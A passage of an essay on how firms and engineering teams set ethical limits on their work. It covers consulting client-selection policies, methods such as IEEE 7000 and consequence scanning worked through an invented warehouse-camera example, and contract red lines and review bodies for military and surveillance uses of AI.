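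The topic test, as worded in the agreement, is more about McKinsey's comfort than anyone's safety. Work that seemed respectable at the time could pass it easily. In its own description of the policy, McKinsey does better by also telling partners to consider unintended consequences, including harm to vulnerable populations.

McKinsey also refuses some work outright, including serving tobacco companies and opioid manufacturers, lobbying for clients, and drug-industry projects that depart from normal pricing. It won't serve defense, intelligence, justice or police institutions in non-democratic countries, with limited exceptions for aid work. It uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index to identify those countries, so a partner with a promising client can't simply call the government democratic. The hardest cases go to the Client Service Risk Committee, a group of senior leaders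 that can decline the work.

In December 2024 McKinsey's US business agreed to criminal charges of conspiring to aid and abet the misbranding of prescription drugs and of obstructing justice. The obstruction charge concerned a senior partner who had destroyed records. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors will drop the charges if the company keeps its promises for five years. McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million, in addition to earlier settlements of $989.9 million over its work for Purdue. McKinsey (2024) stated that it "should not have undertaken sales and marketing work for Purdue Pharma" and wished it had strengthened its controls sooner.

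The agreement made much of the firm's policy binding. McKinsey must complete the five-part assessment before doing any work, and it may not do anything related to marketing, selling, promoting or distributing controlled substances during the agreement's term. McKinsey can't change these terms unless the government signs the amendment. A court can hold the firm in contempt for a breach.

Clients face a stricter process if they or an affiliate have, in the past five years, been convicted of a crime, settled a criminal investigation or been under government supervision as a result of either. These cases go automatically to the risk committee. The committee, the chief legal officer and the chief ethics officer must all approve the work in writing, and the firm must record their names and reasons. The team then reports its main recommendations to the committee every quarter.

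Under this process, Purdue's 2007 guilty plea would have sent the 2009 project to the committee. The 2013 work would probably have gone there too, since Purdue had entered a five-year agreement with government health inspectors in 2007. The committee should also have learned of the plan to visit the heaviest prescribers from the quarterly reports. Its members might still have approved everything, but they would have had to do so under their own names. In 2004, however, Purdue was only under investigation, so the automatic rule would not have applied, and the firm would have depended on partners taking the auditors' report seriously.

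### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read the policy and the agreement, and McKinsey had to link to the agreement from its home page. They can see much less of how the policy works in practice. McKinsey says that the committee and its risk teams review "thousands of cases" a year, but its account of the policy doesn't include how many they refuse. An independent firm audits the compliance program annually and McKinsey's managing partner certifies compliance under oath, but the company's submissions to the government are normally confidential. The outside accountants for McKinsey's *Sustainable and inclusive growth disclosure report* (2025) reviewed data on emissions, renewable energy and some social contributions, but not how McKinsey selects clients.

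Reporting since 2019 has been mixed. Carrier Management (2023) quoted a McKinsey spokesperson saying the firm had more than quintupled its risk, legal, ethics and compliance staff in eight years. It also described sharp criticism of McKinsey for being slow to cut ties with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The published list of refused work would not have settled whether to cut those ties, because it covers certain state institutions in non-democratic countries and leaves most commercial clients there to the committee's judgment.

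In 2021 McKinsey's partners denied the firm's leader, Kevin Sneader, a second term, the first such denial in 40 years. Ethical Systems' *The Real Test for McKinsey After Rejecting CEO Kevin Sneader* connects the vote to a series of ethical lapses, including the opioid work and contracts with authoritarian governments. The vote alone doesn't show whether partners were punishing those lapses or resisting tighter controls. Outsiders would learn more about the policy from a yearly count of the work the firm turned down, with even a rough breakdown by reason, than from the hiring figures or the vote.

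### Two small technology firms

Staff at Viget, a digital agency with nearly 60 full-time employees, consult its published code of ethics when considering a client and again when a project changes direction. *Our Code of Ethics*, last updated in February 2026, rules out work in some fields altogether, such as tobacco and animal testing. Under the code, the agency also avoids projects that damage the environment, spread disinformation or undermine people's well-being.

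Teams at Viget can raise concerns at any stage, including during the sales process, before the agency has committed to the client. Viget also encourages employees to tell their managers which clients they would rather not work with. But Viget's code is meant to guide discussion and doesn't prescribe decisions. It leaves teams to resolve disagreements with leadership through "respectful discourse", which could work well in an agency of 60 but might not when an important client is at stake.

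KUNGFU.AI, an AI consultancy, began by asking its employees to rate 11 kinds of work from 0 (they didn't mind it) to 2 (they would not want to do it), according to its chief executive (Straus, in *KUNGFU.AI's Approach to Ethics*). They objected most strongly to offensive military work, non-democratic states, guns and smoking products. The number of kinds of work each person refused ranged from none to six. With a poll like this, a firm can at least learn which limits its staff already share before a contract makes the question urgent.

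The staff broadly agreed to avoid "offensive military" work, but then had to define it. Straus asks whether the term covers only bullets and explosives, or also trucks that might carry weapons, work for an aerospace company that builds bombers, or any work for the military. One of the two methods the company considered was to have team members discuss each proposal and give it an ethics score. This would be flexible, but it would take time and the result would depend on who presented the facts. Straus also worries that a subjective system makes it easier to compromise on values when business is bad.

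The alternative was a yes-or-no test. Under Straus's example, the firm would reject any project that makes a system more capable or efficient if the system's "express purpose is injury, death or destruction of physical property". This settles some boundary questions. The firm would turn down work on a bomber but could accept work on an ordinary truck, even if the army buys it. But it would also have to turn down missile defense, because its purpose is to destroy incoming missiles, and software for a demolition company. It might still accept work on a general-purpose system for analyzing images, although a customer could use it to choose targets. The test gives salespeople a quick answer, and its mistakes are at least visible enough to correct. The firm would need to try it on a dozen plausible contracts before relying on it.

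### What carries over to salaried engineers

Most engineers don't choose their clients, and neither do most employees of consulting firms. Baranov and Weatherburn point out that analysts rarely consider the ethical difficulties these employees face. The advantages described in the IMC USA guide belong mainly to people who own their firms, like Goldman and Blake. Blake loses one contract by refusing, but an engineer who refuses an assignment may risk their whole income.

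An outside consultant can also go over a manager's head to the organization paying for the advice and, if that fails, leave for other clients. A staff engineer who goes over a manager's head is bypassing their own boss and has to keep working there afterward.

The change-order clause is the consulting practice that transfers best to engineering teams. A team can write down what a project is for and agree that any new use of its data or software needs a new decision from a named person. The team needs only a manager willing to agree to this rule at the start, even if it can't choose its customers. An engineer can also put reservations in writing, as in ICMCI's code, and record who decided to proceed and why.

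Some moments in salaried work do resemble a consultant's opening negotiation, such as a job offer or a transfer to a new project. Viget creates another by asking staff in advance which clients they would avoid. An engineer who says early on that they won't work on weapons gives the manager time to assign someone else. If they first say so when the contract is signed and the deadline is close, the manager is much more likely to treat the objection as a refusal to do the job.

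## How a team writes its standards, step by step

Even if a manager is willing to set limits early, the team still has to work out what they should be. Several organizations have published methods for parts of this work, which together suggest six steps: describe the system, list the people it affects, imagine how it could do harm, sort the results, make someone responsible for them, and get leadership and any customer to agree.

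An invented example runs through all six steps. Ten people are about to build camera software for a customer's warehouse, where forklifts and people on foot use the same aisles. The software will detect near-misses and send clips of them to the warehouse's safety manager, who can put up a mirror or move a crossing before anyone gets hurt.

### Describe the system and its likely uses

The most detailed method is IEEE 7000-2021, a voluntary standard for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. IEEE (2021) published it after five years of work and offers it for free. Two international standards bodies adopted the same text a year later as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). A team using it begins with a "concept of operations", a description of how the system will work and in what setting.

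Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) requires an impact assessment for every AI system, "typically when defining the product vision and requirements", and reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team documents each intended use and explains how the system will solve the problem. It also checks whether the system meets Microsoft's definitions of restricted or sensitive uses, which bring extra requirements. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives other organizations guidance on similar assessments.

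A team can start writing its standards too early or too late. The designers of GOV.UK Forms, a British government service for making online forms, write in *Consequence scanning* (2023) that their workshop method is "not that useful with new and undefined ideas". *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) mentions a telemedicine company that tried value-based engineering after settling its business purpose, when management was reluctant to change it. The best time is probably after the team can describe the product on one page and before anyone signs a contract to deliver it.

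Teammates may also disagree, without realizing it, about what they are building. They can find out by holding an "ethical pause", which Anne Washington of New York University defines as "a planned intervention for reflection to reorient teams toward shared values". In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Kit Miklik describes trying one in May 2021 with a five-person team. The team was researching a successor to GetFood NYC, a pandemic program that had delivered about a million meals a day at its peak.

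The team members first answered five questions anonymously about the need the project was meeting, the grievances of the people it served, its most important issue, equity, and the harms they worried about most. Two researchers from Washington's lab then led an hour's discussion of the answers. The exercise took about a day's work.

The team had been together for more than a month, yet members gave varying answers to every question. Afterwards they had a clearer idea of how to measure success, and they concluded that they had to involve people already working on hunger in the city. Miklik, who led the project, believes the pause uncovered concerns that might otherwise have taken months to find, but there was no second team for comparison. The differences in the answers are more solid evidence, and they are a good reason to have people write down what they think the project is for before they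 discuss it.

The camera team's description fits on half a page. Under "likely uses", the team lists the use the customer requested and three that nobody has requested yet: disciplining careless drivers, comparing shifts, and defending the warehouse against injury claims.

### List the people it affects

Using Microsoft's impact assessment template, the team lists the stakeholders for each intended use of the system, meaning the people who could gain or lose from it. The team then fills in a table with the potential benefits and harms for each stakeholder. An empty cell shows where the team hasn't thought hard enough.

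A table covers only the people the team thought to list. Vallor, in *Ethical Toolkit*, a set of exercises from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, suggests asking whose interests the team has "simply assumed, rather than actually consulted". The team should also ask who might unexpectedly use the product, and who will never use it but will be affected by it. In one of the toolkit's invented cases, a company is designing an app to help young people with autism in social settings. The designers realize they have never asked any of those people whether they want one. They ask, and learn that many don't regard autism as a problem for technology to solve, so the designers change several of their goals.

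Starting from a list of principles can affect which ethical concerns a team finds. Spiekermann and Winkler describe students who analyzed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion store. One group had read a list of common ethical principles and named privacy as the main challenge. Another group skipped the list, visited the store and talked to customers. Those customers cared most about getting help quickly and would share their location in return.

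Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that lists can bias a team, and they want teams to talk to people first. But this was a class exercise, and the customers may not have known what else a retailer could do with their location. The method does bring privacy back later, when the team checks its values against the law and existing ethical guidelines. Talking to people first and then making these checks seems sensible.

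The camera team talks to six warehouse workers, including two from the night shift. It learns that the warehouse turns off half the lights at night to save power. One driver also describes a former employer who used safety cameras to decide whom to fire.

### Imagine the failure and work back to its causes

In a premortem, the team supposes that the product has already failed and works out why. Beard (2019), in *The new rules of ethical design in tech*, recommends this to companies that promise a close review after each scandal but could have done one before launch. The team discusses what would make the product an ethical failure, traces that failure to its root causes, and asks whether it can reduce the risk enough to go ahead.

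Perhaps the most useful of Vallor's premortem questions, which Beard borrows, is "Why would we fail to act?", because the answer concerns the team rather than the product. In another of Vallor's invented cases, a games company investigates an expensive flop and finds that its staff had foreseen all the ethical problems. The creative, technical and marketing teams had communicated poorly, and managers had rewarded "cohesion" in a way that discouraged people from raising worries.

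Vallor also has teams "think about the terrible people" who will want to abuse or weaponize the product. Her example is a tracking device that parents attach to a child's collar. Nothing would stop someone from hiding it in a partner's collar, so the fictional designers set the project aside until they can restrict its use.

Consequence scanning addresses similar questions in less time. Doteveryone, a British think tank on responsible technology, designed it for software teams that work in short cycles. Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning* recommends using it when a team first conceives a product, when it plans the roadmap and when it creates a feature. Each time, the team asks what the intended and unintended consequences are, which it wants to focus on and which it wants to mitigate.

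The GOV.UK Forms team ran a one-hour version before opening its service to more users. People wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's, which makes it harder for the most senior person to influence the others. The prompts included "Who will be accountable when something goes wrong?" The designers say in *Consequence scanning* that they would leave more time for discussion.

IEEE 7000 has teams ask three questions drawn from moral philosophy, supposing each time that people use the system on a large scale:

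- **Utilitarianism:** what benefits and harms would follow, and for whom?
- **Virtue ethics:** how would the system affect people's character in the long run?
- **Duty ethics:** which of the team's own principles would it affect that they consider important enough to preserve in society?

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) evaluated these questions with 71 master's students, who worked on a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine system. After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, the students drew up a product roadmap, the feature plan that companies ordinarily use. They then had six more hours of lectures, this time on the three theories, and analyzed the same product with the three questions.

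The ethical analyses listed ten adverse effects on average, while the roadmaps listed none. The roadmaps included about two groups of affected people, and the ethical analyses added about five more.

The zero for the roadmap is less damning than it looks, because the roadmap instructions asked for product ideas, while the ethical analysis instructions asked for harms. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so the students had more practice by the second one, although the researchers excluded any idea a student had already mentioned. The study also counted ideas without testing whether the harms were likely. Still, these students could name ten harms when asked, and ordinary planning had prompted none of them, which is a good enough reason to ask. The study did not test whether using three ethical theories works better than a premortem.

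The camera team imagines three failures. In the first, a forklift hits someone at night in an aisle where the software had reported no near-misses. The team had tested the software mostly on daytime footage and looked only at the overall score. In the second, an engineer connects the clips to the shift roster for convenience, and the warehouse later dismisses a driver because of the clips. In the third, a manager searches two years of footage for something to use against a worker who has complained. The footage still existed only because nobody had decided to delete it.

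### Sort the results

By this stage the team may have far too many notes. Students who applied the IEEE 7000 questions to a telemedicine start-up in Vienna came up with 54 ways it could violate people's values and 63 values it could promote, according to Spiekermann and Winkler. The team can't turn most of its notes into standards, because nobody would remember so many.

In consequence scanning, a team sorts outcomes into those it can act on, those it can only influence, and those it can only monitor. The GOV.UK Forms team then voted on the riskiest outcomes among those it could act on or influence. This is a good way to decide where to spend effort, but it doesn't identify the harms a team should refuse to cause whatever the benefit. Vallor comes closer with "no-go" risks, which would make a team abandon the project.

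The team can then set standards in advance by sorting the serious harms within its control. If team members would refuse to cause a harm whatever the benefit, and can already describe it well enough to recognize it, they should write a red line. If they could accept the harm below some level, they should write a release condition and set that level now. Everything else goes on a list of matters to watch.

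IEEE 7000 is the most helpful of these methods for wording a release condition, because the team moves in stages from a broad value to something it can test. Spiekermann and Winkler use the example of privacy, one aspect of which is informed consent. The team turns informed consent into a requirement, for instance that the information people receive is "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople", and preferably adds a threshold. It then asks what could prevent the system from meeting the requirement, and designs a technical control against each threat.

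The camera team starts from safety. Because of what the night workers said, it especially wants the software to protect them as well as it protects the day shift. The team therefore sets a maximum rate of missed hazards that each shift must meet separately. The main threat is the dark aisles, so the controls are low-light cameras and plenty of night footage for testing.

Microsoft has its teams do something similar when an AI system might serve some demographic groups worse than others. They document any minimum level of performance for all groups and a maximum difference between groups, and evaluate the system against both. The camera team uses only a minimum level. A limit on the difference alone would be risky, because the team could meet it by making the software worse during the day.

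The team agrees on three standards:

- The software does not identify individual workers. (Red line)
- No release unless missed hazards stay below 5% on every shift. (Release condition)
- The system deletes footage after 30 days. (Release condition, which the system must keep meeting after launch)

The team also decides to watch whether the warehouse stops asking workers to report near-misses once it has cameras. The team can't prevent this, but losing those reports would make every hazard the software misses more serious.

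### Assign an owner, a record and a review date

Doteveryone advises teams to log their answers, assign responsibility for acting on them and feed them into their existing planning. The GOV.UK Forms team turned its results into action tickets, which are harder to forget than a document about ethics because somebody has to close them. It also sorted the main themes into "now", "next" and "later".

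IEEE 7000 has a more thorough record called a Value Register, which links each value to its requirements, threats and controls in a numbered chain. Two years later, an engineer who wants to save money on low-light cameras could follow the chain back and see that the expense was for the night workers.

Microsoft's teams must review their impact assessments at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new release stage. New uses matter most for the camera team, because it has already listed three that the customer might want. After launch, a review can also draw on how people use the product. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applied the method behind IEEE 7000 to conversations with a career-counselling chatbot to identify which values mattered and where the chatbot undermined them.

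The camera team gives each standard to one named engineer, who must produce evidence that the software meets it. The team will review all three standards before every release and every six months. Everyone who signed the page, or their successors, must agree in writing before a standard changes, and the old wording stays on the page with the date and reason for the change. The 30-day figure will probably change first, because the team chose it without knowing how long the safety manager needs to investigate an incident.

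### Get leadership and the customer to agree

In IEEE 7000, executives join representatives of the stakeholders well before the end of the process to rank the values that the team has collected. The ranking determines which values take priority in development. They have to consider whether the organization is using people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking according to their own principles. Two boards could apply these criteria and reach different rankings, but an executive who has taken responsibility for putting safety first will find it more awkward to treat a safety requirement as only the engineers' concern.

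A specialist called a Value Lead guides the process. Spiekermann and Winkler stress that the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics", because managers, engineers and product staff are all supposed to take part.

If the standards depend on outside parties, those parties have to agree to them too. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that a company may have to give up suppliers who won't open their systems to scrutiny. The camera team depends on its customer, the warehouse, because the footage will be stored on the warehouse's servers and the team can't delete it after 30 days without the warehouse's cooperation. The team therefore puts all three standards in the contract. If the warehouse later wants the names of careless drivers, it will have to ask for a change to the contract it signed.

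The team also has to write down on the page who can stop the work when people disagree about whether it meets the standards. Code for America, a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, lets anyone on a data project pause it over an ethical concern without fear of retaliation, though it expects teams to settle most concerns in ordinary meetings. Its *Formalizing an Ethical Data Culture* compares this procedure to the Andon cord in Japanese factories, which any worker can pull to halt the production line.

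If a project team can't settle an ethical question, it goes to the four-person data team. Any two members can use an "ethical veto", which pauses the project while they explain their reasons in a memo to the executives. The executives must meet with the data team within the week. If they agree with the memo, the project ends. If they disagree, an outside expert reviews the question, and the executives then record their final decision and reasons in writing.

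"Veto" is too strong a word, since the executives can still override the decision, though not quickly or without explaining themselves. The low threshold is the best part of the design, because two people worried about a project don't have to win over a majority before anyone listens. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the expert, which could matter a great deal in a bitter dispute. Code for America also doesn't describe the data team ever using the veto, so it's hard to know how well it works when a project is popular with the executives.

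The camera team adopts a simpler version. Any of its ten members can pause a release for two days, and the head of product must sign a written explanation for any override.

### When the release condition fails

Months later, the camera team tests its software on 2,000 hazards. The software misses 76 of them, or 3.8%, which is below 5%. But it misses 36 of the 400 hazards from the night shift, or 9%, compared with 40 of the 1,600 from the day shift, or 2.5%. The condition applies to every shift, so the team can't release the software.

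Suppose the team had left out the words "on every shift". The same software would have passed, because four-fifths of the hazards come from the day shift and dominate the average:

0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 9% = 3.8%

If the daytime results had been the same, the software could have missed 59 of the 400 night hazards, nearly 15%, and still have missed less than 5% overall. The test report would have given only the overall figure, so without anyone concealing anything, the night workers would have had no reason to suspect that it mostly reflected the day shift.

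Even the stricter wording works only if the test includes enough hazards from each shift. If the night test had included only 40, software that misses 9% of hazards in the long run would have had about a one in nine chance of passing by luck. The team should therefore also agree in advance on how many hazards to test.

The product manager has a reasonable objection to the delay: the warehouse has no software now, and catching 91% of the near-misses at night is better than catching none. If the safety manager uses the clips in addition to workers' own reports, releasing the software would probably help. But if the clips replace those reports, the hazards that the software misses will go unreported, mostly in the dark aisles where the team was most worried about them. The team might amend the condition and release the software for the day shift alone. It would have to do so in writing, and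 the document would have to tell everyone who signs it that the software misses 9% of near-misses at night.

### Whether the exercise becomes paperwork

Engineers who have done compliance training may suspect that these steps will produce little besides documents. Medicine and other fields that have long required ethical approval before research starts offer some support for this suspicion. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that the process has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. They want reviewers to look at projects afterwards too. Vallor warns companies about "ethics vaporware", her term for having a values statement, a chief ethics officer and compulsory training but doing nothing to build ethics into the work or reward it.

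A procedure's rules for handling failure can also encourage this. When a Microsoft system misses a release criterion for human oversight, the team must consult its reviewers and document a plan for managing the gap until it is closed. Microsoft doesn't say there that the release must wait, so a team could apparently satisfy the requirement by writing another document. The rule is stricter when evidence shows that a system isn't fit for an intended use. The team must then stop presenting the system to customers as suitable for that use and tell current customers about the problem, fix it, or discontinue the system.

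Microsoft writes in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* that its oversight included every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service. So the reviews do happen, at least for prominent products. A count of the releases that reviewers delayed or changed would be better evidence that the reviews matter.

The evidence on the other side is encouraging, but most of it comes from people with a stake in the methods. Spiekermann, who ran the student experiment with Bednar, was vice-chair of the group that wrote IEEE 7000. Spiekermann and Winkler also quote the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, who said that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and that they would "definitely use it again". A change that large would be more than box-ticking, but it also suggests why a company with a deadline might avoid the full method. Miklik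 and the GOV.UK designers found their own exercises useful and changed their plans afterwards. None of these accounts covers a team's decision about whether to release something.

Some institutions have tried to make the exercise harder to fake by having people outside the project read the answers before deciding on funding. Applicants for European Union research grants fill in an ethics checklist themselves, but two or more independent experts carry out any full screening, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence went further in a pilot that required grant applicants to consider the risks to society. Reviewers gave them feedback so that they could revise their plans, as *Ten simple rules for building and maintaining a responsible data science workflow* describes.

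A small company can't assemble a panel of experts for every product, but it can keep the exercise short enough for people to take it seriously. In *Ethics as a process of reflection and deliberation*, Steen suggests a two-hour workshop or a regular agenda item at monthly project meetings, with outsiders joining some of the discussions. The team should also record what the exercise changes. If it hasn't changed a feature, a date or a contract after a year, the team may have been lucky, but more likely people have stopped reading the standards.

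## Wording and procedures that make a limit hold

People can enforce a limit only if they can tell when someone has broken it, which depends on the wording and on who gets to see the facts. The camera team's release condition worked because a tester could count the missed hazards on each shift and compare the miss rate with the 5% limit. If the team had promised to "take the safety of night workers seriously", they could only have argued about whether a 9% miss rate broke that promise.

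The team's red line, "The software does not identify individual workers", is weaker than it looks. The team never defined "identify", so an engineer could argue that matching a clip to the shift roster doesn't count. It's also unclear whether the line applies if the warehouse hires another firm to run face recognition on the same footage. The team can't see what the warehouse does with the footage, and it never promised to ask. The team did settle who can amend the line, and it wrote "does not". By contrast, the ethical provisions in the classified contract that Google signed with the Pentagon in April 2026 use "should not", which Alex Turner points out in *Why I left Google DeepMind* isn't binding.

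Turner had drafted a much tighter alternative while still at Google, and later published a version for any AI supplier, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026). Google never adopted it. According to Turner, Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who did not evaluate it before Google signed. Experts in military and surveillance law reviewed the draft and suggested improvements, but nobody has tested it on a real contract. It is useful as an unusually complete example of what someone would have to write down.

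### Human control over each use of force

The framework has two red lines, which Turner calls standards. Under the weapons standard, the company's AI "will not be used" in any system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each attack. This standard applies to police and border agencies as well as armed forces, because Turner defines the scope by whether a government customer has coercive power over people.

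Turner's definition requires an identifiable, legally accountable person who forms an independent judgment about the target and the risk to noncombatants. Under a looser policy that required only "a human in the loop", an officer could comply by clicking "approve" all day. If the software sent one officer 400 recommended targets in an eight-hour shift, the officer would have 72 seconds for each, without a break. A system that produces recommendations too quickly for independent judgment fails Turner's definition "regardless of whether a human is nominally present". Reviewers would look at the number of recommendations per person, the time for each decision and the quality of the information, although Turner sets no minimum for any of them.

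"Force" includes causing pain or incapacitation, so a supplier can't escape the rule by arming a robot with a stun gun. The rule also applies when the AI is one component that contributes materially to targeting. Four kinds of work are exempt:

- automatic defenses against incoming weapons
- intelligence analysis that supports a human's choice of target without replacing it
- logistics, planning, communications and similar work
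- research that involves no live use against real targets

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why exceptions should be written into the text of a limit. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a hypothetical case in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's AI could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes Michael's later statement that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it "in real time" for permission to make an exception. No military will agree to call a supplier while a missile is in the air, and Turner's exception would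 make that call unnecessary.

Michael also told Amodei that the Pentagon makes no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Turner's wording avoids some of that dispute because the exception depends on whether the incoming weapon is already in flight. Strikes on launch sites don't qualify, even if the military calls them defensive.

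### No untargeted profiling

The essay *All Lawful Use* describes an AI that searches every message in a large database and gives each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. According to the essay, this is currently lawful. Turner's other red line would forbid it by barring the company's AI from turning bulk data into profiles, risk scores or predictions about people unless investigators have already identified them individually, based on facts particular to them.

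Most of the wording closes loopholes in this limit. Bulk data includes records bought from brokers. The rule applies once data enters a system where the company's AI processes it, so an agency can't argue that it never "collected" the data. Approval to analyze a whole nationality doesn't count as individual identification, even if the agency has every name. An agency also can't use the AI's output to justify examining someone more closely after the AI has flagged them. A human must first find facts about that individual from an independent source.

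The protection varies by place and legal status. The agency needs a judge's order for each person in the United States and for each citizen or permanent resident abroad. For other people abroad, it may analyze identified subjects of lawful operations, and in war zones it may use AI to identify people it didn't know about. Turner presents this difference as a concession to politics and law, and grants that the moral case doesn't depend on nationality.

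Turner's exception for "overt, publicly acknowledged government data analysis for non-intelligence purposes" looks too broad. It is presumably meant to protect ordinary statistics and administration, but an agency could announce a program that scores every visa holder, describe it as administrative, and argue that the exception covers it.

### What the supplier knows and can see

A supplier that promises not to knowingly enable misuse can avoid breaking that promise by choosing not to find out how customers use its product. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic will not "knowingly" provide a product that puts soldiers and civilians at risk. Turner's test is whether the company "knows or has substantial reason to believe" that a customer's use would break a standard. A company meets this test if it knows, if a reasonable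 person doing due diligence would have reached that conclusion, or if the facts would have led a reasonable person to ask questions and the company didn't ask. The company is therefore not protected if its salesperson avoids asking why a border agency wants face matching.

Asking helps only if somebody can check the answers. Under the framework, any work covered by the two standards must run in the company's own cloud, or on customer hardware with a live connection to the company, so that the company can monitor use and suspend service within 72 hours of a reasonable suspicion. If the customer obstructs monitoring, the company suspends service within 15 days unless it regains access.

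Customers can still have air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, for jobs such as translation and maintenance. The company would supply narrow models for these systems, remove their other abilities as far as possible, and license them for a year at a time. Turner concedes that cutting off a military customer during operations would meet resistance, and allows lesser restrictions where a full suspension would endanger people.

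### A review body that cannot block a contract

A seven-member body reviews contracts that might involve either standard before anyone signs them. It issues findings but can't block a contract. Turner wanted a plan that Google's leaders might accept, and so tried to make overrides visible rather than prevent them.

| Part of the procedure | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|
| At least four members come from AI research and two from the public-sector business, who step aside from their own teams' deals | Salespeople judge contracts that they profit from |
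| Members have ten business days, which they can extend by ten | Reviews drag on and leaders start bypassing them |
| Only the chief scientist or chief executive can order an override, and must explain it in writing | A sales manager waves a contract through |
| AI staff see a yearly count of overrides | Leaders ignore one finding after another without anyone noticing |
| Nobody can change the monitoring tools without the body's approval | A customer or sales team switches off the means of detecting a breach |
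| Leaders give AI staff 30 days' notice and disclose open findings before they change or dissolve the body | Leaders drop the limits quietly, as Turner believes Google did with its 2018 principles |

The body advises on everything except the rule on monitoring tools, where it decides. Turner also anticipated slower ways of weakening the body, so cutting its budget, leaving a seat empty for more than 30 days or moving AI work out of its reach all require notice.

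Staff would learn only a limited amount from the yearly count. If it showed 40 reviews, three findings of non-compliance and three overrides, they would know that leaders had overridden every finding, but not which contracts were involved or why, because the findings stay confidential. A year without overrides could mean that the contracts complied or that the members were too timid to find against them. The chief scientist appoints all seven members and can remove any of them by giving written reasons. Employees can, however, ask about a project they work on, and if leaders overrode a finding on it, they have a right to refuse further work on it.

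A company lawyer attends every discussion so that the company can claim attorney-client privilege and withhold the records from people who sue it. Turner offers this protection as a reason for companies to agree. The claim might fail, since a lawyer's presence doesn't by itself make a business discussion privileged. If it succeeds, people harmed by a contract could not obtain the findings about that contract through a lawsuit.

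The rules on when leaders must explain an override also need tightening. Under one passage, a new contract must wait until leaders correct the problem or explain in writing why they are going ahead. Another gives them 30 days to explain, which a company in a hurry would prefer.

### How Axon's ethics board fared

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts that could only advise. In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras because the technology wasn't reliable enough. It said the technology should first at least work equally well across races and genders, which is close to a release condition. Axon publicly agreed. The advice was fairly easy to follow, since Axon wasn't yet selling the feature, and the company kept to it for years. By December 2025, though, police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that compared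 faces with a watch list.

In 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced plans to develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. Smith had gone ahead despite the vote, and it was apparently the resignations and the public criticism around them that led to the pause.

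Turner's procedure would have required a written override before Axon signed a contract covered by the standards, but it doesn't cover announcements like Smith's. Axon's advisers also had careers elsewhere, while most of Turner's reviewers would be employees, who would lose far more by resigning. The framework protects them from retaliation, and those who resign over how findings were handled tell all AI staff the general reason. The public wouldn't necessarily hear about it, though, and public attention probably mattered a good deal in Axon's case.

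### Anthropic's limits and OpenAI's contract

Anthropic had limits against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in its Pentagon work. Amodei describes fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", so a system in which an officer handles 400 targets a day might be allowed, because the officer is still in the loop. "Mass" is also vague, since it's unclear whether profiling 5,000 protesters would qualify. "Domestic" means the surveillance limit doesn't protect foreigners abroad. Turner first asked Google for similar protections only for Americans, and later regretted asking for so little.

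The Pentagon said publicly that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggests that the dispute could rest on what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". If so, both sides could have sincerely signed the same sentence and later disagreed about what it meant. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Fortune that a proposed compromise contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

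OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the company's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon may use the AI "for all lawful purposes", subject to some limits. One limit is that the AI will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". But the Pentagon writes its own policy, so it might be able to relax this limit without changing the contract.

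OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, a procurement-law analysis, Tillipman (2026) objects that the public can't assess this without seeing the full agreement. Even the existing policy is permissive. Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily require a human to decide on each attack.

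The original terms of OpenAI's Pentagon contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so monitoring with even a small constraint might have been permitted. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that OpenAI staff said the contract ruled out analyzing bulk data on Americans, but did not identify a clause when asked where it did so. On March 2, OpenAI announced new language that explicitly covers commercially acquired data, which is an improvement.

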